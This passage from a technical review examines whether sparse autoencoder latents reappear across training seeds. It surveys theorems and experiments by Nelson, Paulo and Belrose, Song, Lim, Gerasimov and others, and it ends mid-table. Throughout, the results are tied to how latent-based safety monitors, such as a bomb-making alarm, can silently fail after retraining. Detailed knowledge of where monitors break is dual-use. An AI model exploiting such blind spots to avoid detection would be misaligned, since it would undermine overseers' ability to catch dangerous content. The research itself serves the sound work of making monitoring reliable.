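Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so an SAE's size is a guess. If the guess is too high, Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem still guarantees some of the original directions. Let $r$ be the number of chosen sets that contain each latent. A dictionary with $\bar{m}$ latents instead of $m$ must then contain at least

$$m - (r-1)(\bar{m} - m)$$

of the true directions, up to noise. In the ring of 16 latents, each latent belongs to three triples, so every surplus latent costs two guaranteed directions. An SAE with 18 latents must recover at least 12 of the 16, and one with 24 need not recover any.

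The guarantee runs out much sooner at realistic sizes. With 16,384 true directions, 64 active at a time and the same ring design, each surplus latent reduces the number of guaranteed directions by 63. An SAE with 260 latents too many (1.6%) has only four guaranteed directions left. The number falls more slowly in designs where each latent belongs to fewer sets.

The theorem also leaves open which directions survive. Two runs that each recover 12 of the 16 might have only eight in common.

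### Do TopK autoencoders meet the conditions?

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that TopK SAEs meet the conditions of Hillar and Sommer's theorem, which makes the dictionary unique given enough data. TopK makes every code $k$-sparse by construction, and training pushes the reconstruction error towards zero. The remaining condition, the spark condition, is that no two different $k$-sparse codes decode to the same vector. The paper derives this from a round-trip property, which requires that decoding any $k$-sparse code and encoding the result returns the original code. If two different codes decoded to the same vector, the encoder would have to return both for a single input, which is impossible.

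They tested the argument on artificial data with 16 random directions in eight dimensions, three active at a time, and 50,000 samples. The TopK SAE matched the true directions with a mean cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. The conditions were close to ideal. Each of the 560 possible triples had 89 samples on average, and four per triple are enough in Hillar and Sommer's random construction. The SAE also had the right number of latents and the right $k$.

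The round-trip property is the weakest part of the argument. To derive it, Song and colleagues assume that reconstruction error is zero and that every possible $k$-sparse code occurs for some training input. There are infinitely many such codes, so a finite dataset can only approximate this coverage, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

More data would not solve the problem, because the encoder is too simple. To return every code exactly when at least two latents are active, the encoder's single matrix times the dictionary would have to equal the $m \times m$ identity matrix. The identity has rank $m$, but the product has rank at most $n$, the dimension of the activation vector. An SAE with more latents than dimensions ($m > n$) therefore cannot have the round-trip property for all codes.

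O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved a general version of this limit in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. The shortfall, which they call the amortisation gap, is the difference between the best sparse code for an input and the best code a one-step encoder can produce. Their theorem concerns the whole range of possible codes, so an SAE can still encode many individual inputs correctly.

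The uniqueness theorems apply to any dictionary that fits the data, but they don't establish whether training will find one. The loss is non-convex, so gradient descent can reach different solutions from different seeds, and Hillar and Sommer left open the conditions for convergence. In addition, no SAE on a real language model reaches zero error. Garfinkle and Hillar's result allows some error, but in general nobody can efficiently compute how much.

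Song and colleagues' simulations show what happens when the dictionary size is wrong. When an SAE had 160 latents for 80 true directions, it matched those directions with a mean cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. With spare latents, each run could learn any of several good versions of the same direction. When the SAE had 80 latents for 800 true directions, the two figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60. On a real language model, their best TopK SAEs matched each other at about 0.80.

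Agreement between runs would not prove that the features were right, either. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE that has no biases and whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. In one example, two features with opposite directions have true activations of 1.0 and 0.8. They nearly cancel, and the optimal SAE gives them activations of 0.2 and 0. The paper proves that the optimum is unique and correct only when features are so sparse that almost no input contains two of them. When features are less sparse, every run could converge to the same optimum and still badly underestimate a dangerous feature.

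### The same dictionary with different codes

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, drop the question of true features and ask only whether separate runs agree. Suppose two SAEs trained on unlimited data from the same source have encoders $f$ and $f'$ and dictionaries $D$ and $D'$. The SAE is nearly identifiable if some reordering with sign changes, $\Pi$, gives

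$$\|f(h) - \Pi f'(h)\| \le \epsilon_z \quad \text{and} \quad \|D - D'\Pi^\top\| \le \epsilon_D$$

for almost every input. The first inequality concerns the codes and the second the dictionary. The definition is useful only if both error terms are small, since a large enough allowance would let almost any pair of SAEs pass.

Their impossibility theorem shows that the second inequality does not imply the first. They construct a dictionary for which every accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents. For a small example with the toy directions, suppose the dictionary contains chemistry (1, 0), weapons (0, 1), explosive chemistry (0.8, 0.6) and bomb-making (0.6, 0.8), with two latents active at a time. One encoder represents the activation vector (7, 7) as 7 units of chemistry and 7 of weapons. Another uses 5 units of explosive chemistry and 5 of bomb-making.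 Both reconstruct the vector exactly from the same dictionary, with no active latent in common. A monitor that raises the alarm when bomb-making exceeds 4 would do so only with the second encoder.

The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, so close agreement between directions does not prove that the codes agree. It does not show that every dictionary behaves this way, or whether training would ever produce the alternative encoder.

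### When the codes must agree

To exclude such cases, Nelson and colleagues build on the restricted isometry property from signal processing, which requires that decoding roughly preserves the length of a sparse code:

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

A small $\delta$ means that the latents involved are nearly at right angles. If two directions have a cosine of 0.96, $\delta$ must be at least 0.96. The four-direction example fails because the combination (7, 7, −5, −5) decodes to zero, which requires a $\delta$ of at least 1.

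Checking every possible set of latents is infeasible for a large dictionary. The approximate version combines the latents active on one input with those active on another, and requires the inequality to hold only for these combined sets. This condition can be measured on a trained SAE, but any guarantee based on it covers only the distribution of inputs that the SAE was trained on.

The positive theorem applies to two SAEs that both satisfy this condition with $\delta < 1$. It also requires varied data. For each latent, there must be two inputs whose active sets share only that latent, and the activations within each set must vary in all $k$ dimensions. If no reconstruction error exceeds $\epsilon$, the bounds are

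$$\|d_i - s_i d'_{\pi(i)}\| \le 2\rho, \qquad \|z - \Pi z'\| \le \frac{2}{1-\delta}\left(\rho\,(B+\epsilon)\sqrt{k} + \epsilon\sqrt{1-\delta}\right)$$

where

$$\rho = \left(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\right)\frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\epsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}$$

The first bound limits how far apart matched directions can be, up to a sign $s_i$, and the second limits how far apart the codes can be. $B$ is the maximum length of an activation vector, and $\zeta$ is larger when the codes are more varied. Both bounds shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. Like Hillar and Sommer's proof, this one matches the subspaces that the two SAEs use, then intersects them to match single latents. The code bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt{k}$ because small errors in many active directions add up.

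After the paper was accepted, its authors formalised the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from GPT-6 Astra. They found that the original assumption about varied activations was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one. Lean has checked the explicit bounds, but one step, which derives the required variety from the new assumption, still has only a conventional proof.

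The theorem also requires a very small reconstruction error, $\rho \le \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{1-\delta}$. For activation vectors of length 1 and 40 active latents, the error vector can be at most about 0.007 long, even when all directions are at right angles. The TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on a real language model had a mean squared error of 0.166, so a typical error vector was about 0.41 long, roughly sixty times the limit. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that two runs of these SAEs will agree, though it does identify what helps them agree.

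### Synthetic data and real activations

Nelson and colleagues then measured how far separate runs agree. They trained SAEs with different seeds on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using 512 million tokens. Each SAE had 4,096 latents for 768 dimensions, with 40 of them active at a time. They also used DINOv2, an image model, and two synthetic datasets of the same dimensions, one with independent random directions and one with clustered directions.

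For each pair of runs, they matched latents one to one by cosine similarity and computed the mean cosine, which measures dictionary consistency. For code consistency, they took the latents active in either run on the same input and calculated the fraction active in both. They compared a standard TopK SAE with three versions, each of which adds one change to the version before:

- AbsTopK keeps the $k$ scores with the largest absolute values, so a latent can have a negative activation. A standard TopK SAE needs two latents to represent a direction and its opposite.
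- iSAE, short for identifiable SAE, adds a training penalty that pushes latents likely to be active together towards right angles.
- iSAE-ME replaces the one-step encoder with five steps, each of which corrects the previous code.

In each cell of the table, the first number is the mean cosine between matched directions and the second is the overlap between active latents.

| SAE | Synthetic, independent | Synthetic, clustered | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
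|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 / 0.113 | 0.633 / 0.149 | 0.813 / 0.398 | 0.836 / 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 / 0.487 | 0.804 / 0.393 | 0.873 / 0.631 | 0.862 / 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.933 / 0.487 | 0.843 / 0.497 | 0.858 / 0.526 | 0.846 / 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 / 0.997 | 0.932 / 0.873 | 0.797 / 0.375 | 0.807 / 0.356 |

On Pythia-160M, the TopK dictionaries agree fairly well, at 0.813, but the overlap between their active latents is only 0.398. Each run has 40 active latents, so on a typical input about 23 of them have an active counterpart in the other run and 17 don't.

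On synthetic data, the full set of changes almost eliminates the problem. AbsTopK brings a large improvement, but the comparison favours it because the synthetic codes contain as many negative values as positive, and a TopK SAE of the same size cannot represent them all. The five-step encoder then raises the overlap on the independent directions from 0.487 to 0.997. To confirm that the simple encoder had been the limiting factor there, Nelson and colleagues applied a separate sparse coding algorithm to the AbsTopK dictionaries, and its codes had an overlap of 0.914.

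The results on real activations are quite different. AbsTopK still helps on Pythia-160M, where it raises the overlap to 0.631, or about 31 matches out of 40, but makes reconstruction slightly worse. It makes almost no difference on DINOv2. On Pythia, the penalty makes the dictionaries better conditioned and the separate algorithm's codes more consistent, but it makes the SAE's own codes less consistent. The penalty improves the SAE's overlap only on DINOv2.

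On both real models, the five-step encoder has the lowest reconstruction error of the four, yet its dictionaries and codes agree less across runs than those of the plain TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training is now the main obstacle, with different runs settling on different good solutions. They also mention that the SAEs may be too small for the data. Better reconstruction did not make the runs more consistent at these error levels, although it should help according to the theorem.

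### What the overlap means for a monitor

This becomes a problem when an operator retrains the SAE and moves a rule from an old latent to its closest match. A monitor that keeps its SAE is unaffected. On Pythia-160M, about 57% of a TopK SAE's active latents had an active counterpart in the other run, so a monitor that relied on an average latent could miss over 40% of the tokens it used to detect, even if the matched directions looked similar.

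The loss for a real alarm could be smaller, because the overlap counts weak and strong activations equally. The codes of the two TopK runs differed by 0.492 of their average length, whereas an overlap of 0.398 would produce a difference of about 0.93 if every active latent had the same strength. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to involve weak activations, which would fall below a high alarm threshold. An alarm based on the maximum over a whole conversation can also still fire when some tokens are missed.

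These are averages over all latents, and common latents contribute most to them, so they don't measure how well a rarely active latent for bomb-making would survive. To find out, an operator can run both SAEs on the same harmful and harmless examples and compare the alarms. This is a more direct test than the cosine between two decoder directions.

An operator with labelled examples can avoid much of the difficulty by fitting a new rule to the new codes. Nelson and colleagues also trained classifiers on labelled examples to identify known concepts from small groups of each SAE's latents. All four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909, despite large differences in consistency. Two runs can therefore be about equally useful for detection even if they distribute the relevant information differently among their latents. An operator who has only the old latent's name and threshold still depends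 on the codes staying the same.

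## How many latents reappear when only the random seed changes?

The uniqueness theorems guarantee nothing for SAEs of ordinary size, so researchers have to train the same SAE more than once and compare the results. The two best-known comparisons seem to contradict each other. Paulo and Belrose found that fewer than half of the latents in one run had a counterpart in another. Song and colleagues measured an average similarity of about 0.80 between runs and concluded that high consistency is attainable. The two groups also disagree about which type of SAE is more stable.

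### Two runs, then nine

Paulo and Belrose (January 2025; ICLR 2026) trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. The cosine similarities between matched latents fell into two groups, one of close counterparts and one of pairs with little in common. By the paper's strict test, which uses both encoder and decoder directions, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from larger SAEs, with 131,072 latents.

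EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported a shared fraction of 53% in an earlier post that used the same layer, SAE size and cut-off. It is unclear why the two figures differ, so the exact percentage shouldn't carry much weight. In the post, EleutherAI justifies the 0.7 cut-off by noting that it excludes over 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings give different partners.

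Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs with new seeds, and about 35% of latents still had no counterpart after eight comparisons. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would remain unmatched ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). Latents must therefore differ greatly in how reliably they reappear, as Gerasimov and colleagues later confirmed with 96 runs. A curve that levels off above zero also fitted the results better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unmatched even with many more seeds.

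Of the latents missing from one other run, about 60% (35 of 58) were missing from all eight. If an operator retrains once and can't find a latent, another seed probably won't recover it.

### What changes the overlap

Paulo and Belrose also varied the training settings one at a time. The fraction of shared latents fell with larger dictionaries and higher $k$, and rose with longer training. It was nearly constant across the model's middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

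Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) measured two of these effects in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70M and called a latent stable if both other runs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and only 3.4% at $k = 256$. Many latents at $k = 256$ were dead, meaning they never fired, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable.

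Training time mattered just as much. Among latents that matched in both other runs or in neither, the share that matched in both rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. A low overlap can therefore mean that training stopped too early.

Overlap between seeds falls as SAEs get larger, which is a bad sign for large production dictionaries. The SAE in which OpenAI found its "toxic persona" latent has 2.1 million latents, 16 times as many as the largest SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared. It is unknown whether the overlap keeps falling at that size, and checking with one-to-one matching would take a lot of computation. EleutherAI needed eight hours and over 300 GB of memory to match 131,072 latents, and the computing time grows with the cube of the dictionary size, so matching 2.1 million would take about 4,000 times as long. Nearest-neighbour matching needs much less computation.

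These comparisons may also all overestimate how many latents would reappear after a real retraining. Both teams, Paulo and Belrose and Lim and colleagues, fed every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the runs easier to match, but they did not test a different order. An operator who retrains an SAE a year later is likely to use different data as well.

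### Good descriptions of latents that don't come back

Unmatched latents could be harmless if they were all noise, since nobody would build a monitor on them. To check whether they were, Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B describe each latent from 40 examples of text that activates it. The model then had to use the description to tell 100 activating texts from 100 non-activating ones. Its average accuracy was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5.

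Latents found in more runs had better descriptions on average, but many latents found in only one run also had descriptions that scored well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on single characters or fragments inside longer words. The description of another unmatched latent, for definite articles and other common words in legal language, scored 0.91.

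Paulo and Belrose chose these examples to show the contrast, so the examples don't indicate how common such cases are. They do show that a clear, accurate label is no evidence that a latent will reappear after retraining. Someone who picks latents for a monitor by reading their descriptions could easily pick one that exists in only one dictionary.

### Average similarity between dictionaries

Song and colleagues proposed a different measure in May 2025, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). It matches the latents of two dictionaries one to one and averages the cosine similarities of all the pairs. For dictionaries with $m$ directions each, $a_i$ and $a'_j$, it is

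$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|a_i \cdot a'_{\pi(i)}|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one matchings. The earlier toy dictionaries A and B had a best total of 2.10 over three pairs, so their PW-MCC is 0.70. The measure has no cut-off, and a poor match lowers the average without counting as a failure.

They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens and three seeds. For each SAE type, they tried several sparsity settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. The best TopK SAE reached 0.818, which the paper rounds to 0.80. The revised conference version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), keeps this result and recommends that researchers report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

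Latents with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe the latents in sampled pairs and rate how alike the two descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above about 0.58 averaged 8.28, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.12.

### Too many latents for common features, too few for rare ones

In the synthetic experiments described earlier, agreement between runs fell when the SAE had too many latents, and fell further when it had too few. An SAE for a language model can have both problems at once, because some features are far more common than others. Song and colleagues divided 800 synthetic directions into ten equal clusters with very unequal frequencies, then trained an SAE with 80 latents. The number of latents each cluster received was roughly proportional to its frequency to the power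 of 1.4, so a cluster ten times as common as another would get about 25 times as many. The most common cluster would get about 38 of the 80 latents and the rarest one or two, although each cluster contains 80 true directions.

Rare features should therefore be less consistent, and on Pythia-160M they were:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Mean similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
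| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

A latent for bomb-making could easily belong in the first two rows, since few ordinary texts are about making bombs. It would then be less likely to reappear than the overall average of 0.80 suggests, but it still might. The similarities in the first row have a standard deviation of 0.28, so some rare latents match well and others hardly at all.

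The researchers' frequency measure may exaggerate the trend. They describe each pair by the lower of its two firing rates, so a common latent paired with one that rarely fires counts as rare. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern. The latents that fired least often had no counterpart in any other run, but many unmatched latents fired more often than latents found in all nine runs.

### Can 42% and 0.80 both be right?

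Part of the conflict comes from comparing an average similarity with a count of latents above a cut-off. Suppose 42% of latents match with a similarity of 0.95 and the other 58% with 0.69. The average similarity is then 0.80, yet only 42% pass a cut-off of 0.7. In principle, both papers' results could come from the same pair of dictionaries.

In real SAEs, though, the poor matches fall far below the cut-off. Latents in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had an average similarity of 0.72 when their encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 when they didn't. The overall average must lie between these values, so it cannot reach 0.80. These figures are not quite comparable with PW-MCC, because they average encoder and decoder similarities, while PW-MCC uses only the decoder. Still, the two teams' SAEs probably differed in stability, and the choice of measure explains only part of the gap.

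Lim and colleagues' results support this reading. Their SAEs for Pythia-160M had an average best-match similarity of 0.80, almost the same as Song's, and 67% of the latents were stable across all three runs. So two thirds of latents can be shared when the average is 0.80, even if each latent has to reappear in both other runs. But their test was easier in one respect, because it ignored the encoder.

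| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from Pythia-160M | Feedforward output, layer 6 | Residual stream, layer 8 | Residual stream, layer 6 |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 | 12,288 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million | 1 billion, with repeats |
| Directions compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder | Decoder |
| Result for TopK | 42% shared | 0.818 average | 0.80 average, 67% stable |

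The residual stream is the running vector that every layer of the model reads and adds to. Of the differences in the table, dictionary size is the most plausible cause of the gap between the two results, because Paulo and Belrose's experiments show that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. Song and colleagues also selected their settings for consistency, which gives a higher result. Training time can't explain the gap, since Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens and longer training normally raises overlap.

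The shared fraction is easier for an operator to use than the average. If a monitor relies on 16 typical latents, a shared fraction of 42% means that about 7 would have a counterpart after retraining, and 67% means that about 11 would. The operator would have to refit the rule in either case.

### Are TopK or ReLU SAEs more stable?

Before 2025, the evidence suggested that the seed had little effect on which features an SAE learned. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 and found similar features with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose cite this study and one by Leask and colleagues as finding that SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds shared over 90% of their latents.

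Paulo and Belrose attribute the gap to smaller dictionaries and to using ReLU instead of TopK. Size seems unlikely to explain Braun's result, because that dictionary started with 46,080 latents, of which about 26,000 stayed alive. The type of SAE may matter more. When Paulo and Belrose compared types on GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. They suggest that TopK's abrupt switching between latents makes training more likely to end in different solutions.

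The training objective can matter too. When Braun and colleagues trained SAEs only to preserve the model's predictions, not to reconstruct its activations, different seeds produced quite different features. Training the SAEs to reproduce the activations of later layers as well restored the agreement between seeds.

Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking of TopK and ReLU on both of their models. The table gives the PW-MCC of the best setting for each SAE type. A gated SAE computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

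| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| Gated | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.474 | 0.572 |

Dead latents probably account for much of the ReLU result. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, including latents that never fire, and the ReLU SAEs on Pythia had many pairs with a similarity near zero. If 40% of latents were dead and had a similarity of zero, and the rest matched at 0.80, the average would be 0.48. Such an SAE could still be adequate for a monitor, which only uses latents that fire.

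Tuning is another possible cause. Song and colleagues compared the types at their own best sparsity settings, whereas Paulo and Belrose compared them at matched sparsity. On Pythia, the best ReLU SAE had the strongest penalty tested and the best TopK SAE had the smallest $k$ tested. Both might have become more consistent with even sparser codes, so the experiment does not show how much their consistency differs when each type is at its best.

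Results on synthetic data also conflict. In Song's small test, TopK did much better than ReLU. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 768 dimensions and about 60 active directions per sample. With 3,072 equally common true directions, both recovered the dictionary almost perfectly, at a mean cosine of 0.98. With 6,144 directions, ReLU still reached 0.97 but TopK fell to 0.81. With 9,216, ReLU reached 0.78 and TopK 0.23.

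In the same experiments, SAEs that recovered the true dictionary better also agreed more across seeds. Choi's team suggests that differences in dictionary size and feature frequency may explain why earlier synthetic studies disagreed about whether SAEs work. These differences could also explain the dispute over TopK and ReLU. Neither type looks more stable in general, and the large difference between JumpReLU's two scores shows that the ranking can depend heavily on the model.

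### Do matched latents fire on the same text?

Lim and colleagues tested whether latents with similar decoder directions also fire on the same inputs. They correlated the activations of each stable latent with those of its best match in another run. On Pythia-70M, the median correlation was 0.90 at both $k = 64$ and $k = 128$. The median correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03, so the best match was usually the right latent rather than one of several nearby directions.

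That is the best evidence that a monitor can move to a new dictionary by following its matches. It can be consistent with the overlap of only 0.398 that Nelson and colleagues measured between the active latents of two runs, because their overlap includes latents without a good match and gives weak activations the same weight as strong ones. Lim and colleagues looked only at stable latents and measured correlation, which strong activations influence more. They also left out latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. Many latents for rare dangerous topics would fall below that limit.

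A good dictionary also doesn't guarantee accurate activations. In the easiest setting Choi and colleagues tested, both SAE types recovered the true directions with a score of 0.98, but their activations correlated with the true ones at only 0.83 for ReLU and 0.86 for TopK. Computing a better code for each input with the same dictionary raised the correlations to 0.98 for ReLU and 0.95 for TopK, so much of the error came from the encoder, which a comparison of decoder directions ignores.

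In the worst case, a latent matches a feature's direction almost exactly but never fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) looked for such cases in a small artificial model with 22 well-represented features. For each feature, a well-trained TopK SAE had a latent with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Two of these latents, both with similarities above 0.999, never fired in 500 samples that contained the matching feature.

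The cause was a pair of features pointing in opposite directions. Suppose a latent has direction (0.6, 0.8) and one feature has direction (−0.6, −0.8). Their cosine is −1, which counts as a perfect match if the sign is ignored. But the feature gives the latent a negative score, and the SAE sets negative scores to zero. The latent therefore fires only for the other feature in the pair, and training a better SAE wouldn't change that.

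Bal also reports that 17 of all 22 pairs (77%) never fired in a poorly trained SAE, but identifies only one of those 17 as having passed the cut-off of 0.90. In a later run with fixed random behaviour, 3 of the 18 matches above the cut-off never fired. Good matches can therefore fail in this way, but much less often than 77% of the time.

Evidence from real language models is limited. Bal tested a published SAE for GPT-2 on 83 concepts, using a lower cut-off of 0.5 because the true directions are unknown. Only seven concepts had a match above 0.5, and one of the matched latents never fired on the test prompts. One latent was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so the closest match can be a poor guide to what a latent represents.

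These tests compare latents with known or estimated features rather than with latents from another seed, but they expose a weakness in the measures used to compare seeds. PW-MCC also ignores the sign, so it would count two opposite latents as identical. Paulo and Belrose's test keeps the sign and also compares encoder directions, so it is more relevant to a monitor. But it omits the encoder's biases and the competition between latents for the $k$ active places, so two latents can pass it and still fire on different text.

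## Which latents reappear, and are the safety-relevant ones among them?

An operator who retrains an SAE needs to know whether a monitor's latents will reappear, and the overall overlap between two dictionaries doesn't show this. To measure it for individual latents, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seed. These were TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 active at a time. Every run used the same billion tokens in the same order.

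### A reappearance probability for each latent

The researchers chose one run as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other 95. A latent reappears in a run if some decoder direction there has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. Its reappearance probability is the share of runs in which this happens:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i, d_j^{(s)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

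Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. A latent found in 76 of the 95 runs has a probability of 0.8, so it is neither.

The average was about 0.75, so an operator who picked 16 latents at random could expect about 12 to reappear. But latents tended towards the extremes, with 52.2% stable, 9.8% unstable, and relatively few near the middle. These percentages are approximate, since the paper's comparison of layers gives 44.7% and 8.0% for the same layer and dictionary size.

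The share of latents that are unstable varies widely by layer and model. With 16,384 latents, it fell from 21.9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3.1% at layer 10, and it was 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. The highest share was 46.8%, at layer 7 of Pythia-160M with 65,536 latents.

### What stable and unstable latents respond to

A language model described each latent from the texts that activate it. Descriptions of unstable latents were mostly about spelling, such as words that begin with "wr" or "Tro". Descriptions of stable latents were more often about meaning or grammar, such as words related to peace or reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the descriptions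 alone.

These differences are easy to overinterpret because the comparison included over six times as many stable latents as unstable ones. Even among the compared latents whose description contains "substring", about 65% are stable. Among those whose description contains "phrase", about 98% are.

Unstable latents also matter less to the model on ordinary text. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of latents and measured how much the SAE's reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions got worse. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Removing the stable latents still did much more damage. This is only weak reassurance for a monitor, because a latent that fires on one dangerous request in a million tokens hardly affects the average prediction, even if it is a good detector.

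A builder who picks the latents with the largest effect on the model can get the least stable ones. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In five of the ten models tested, including GPT-2, the top 50 latents had a counterpart in another run only 5–11% of the time, compared with 47–63% for the whole dictionary.

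The cause is a few extremely large activation values that language models produce on certain tokens. In the middle layers, these values put 70–99.9% of the variation in activations along a single direction. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strongly they fire, so one latent can reproduce that direction, or several can together if their other components cancel. The group differs from run to run, and removing one latent from it disrupts the cancellation and causes a lot of damage.

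Only about 1% of latents are involved, so Gerasimov's random sets would contain few of them. Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and reappearance across the whole dictionary. When they left out the latents that overlap with the dominant direction, the 50 most important remaining latents reappeared 77.5–96% of the time. Someone building a monitor can also exclude those overlapping latents without retraining anything.

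### SAE type, longer training and a random model

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of SAE at the same layer of GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
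| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs are by far the most stable but reconstruct worst. As $k$ rises, a TopK SAE reconstructs better but becomes less stable. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$, falls between the two. JumpReLU has about a third as many unstable latents as TopK at the same explained variance of 0.902. These results support Paulo and Belrose's ranking of ReLU above TopK in stability, though Song and colleagues found the reverse on other models.

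Longer training makes TopK latents more stable, but with diminishing returns. As the training budget rose from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights to check whether latents would reappear even if the model had learned nothing. The share of stable latents collapsed. Many of the latents from this random model still got descriptions that predicted their activations well, so a good description is no evidence that the model has learned the feature. In their conference abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues therefore recommend stability as a "null check" for work with SAEs.

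Combining several runs produced a more stable dictionary than a single TopK run. The researchers pooled the latents of several SAEs, dropped near-duplicates with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. After brief tuning on about 2 million tokens, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. It did slightly better at detecting a labelled concept with a single latent (0.673 versus 0.656) and slightly worse on two tests of removing concepts.

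Pooling requires several training runs, and some latents became less reproducible again during tuning. Pooling could also hurt a safety monitor, because it favours latents that appear in many runs. If a latent for a rare kind of attack appears in only a few runs, the pooled dictionary may leave it out.

### One subspace, different directions

When a latent fails to reappear, the new dictionary may still contain the same information in another form. Gerasimov and colleagues propose that some features share a subspace with fewer dimensions than there are features. An SAE can reconstruct activations in that subspace with many different sets of directions at similar loss, so the set it learns depends on the seed. Individual latents then differ between runs, although together they cover the same subspace.

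A plane is enough to show this. Suppose run A learns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and run B learns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The bomb-making prompt (3, 4) and the question about medieval swords (0, 5) then get these codes:

| Input | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb-making, (3, 4) | 3, 4 | 5, 0 |
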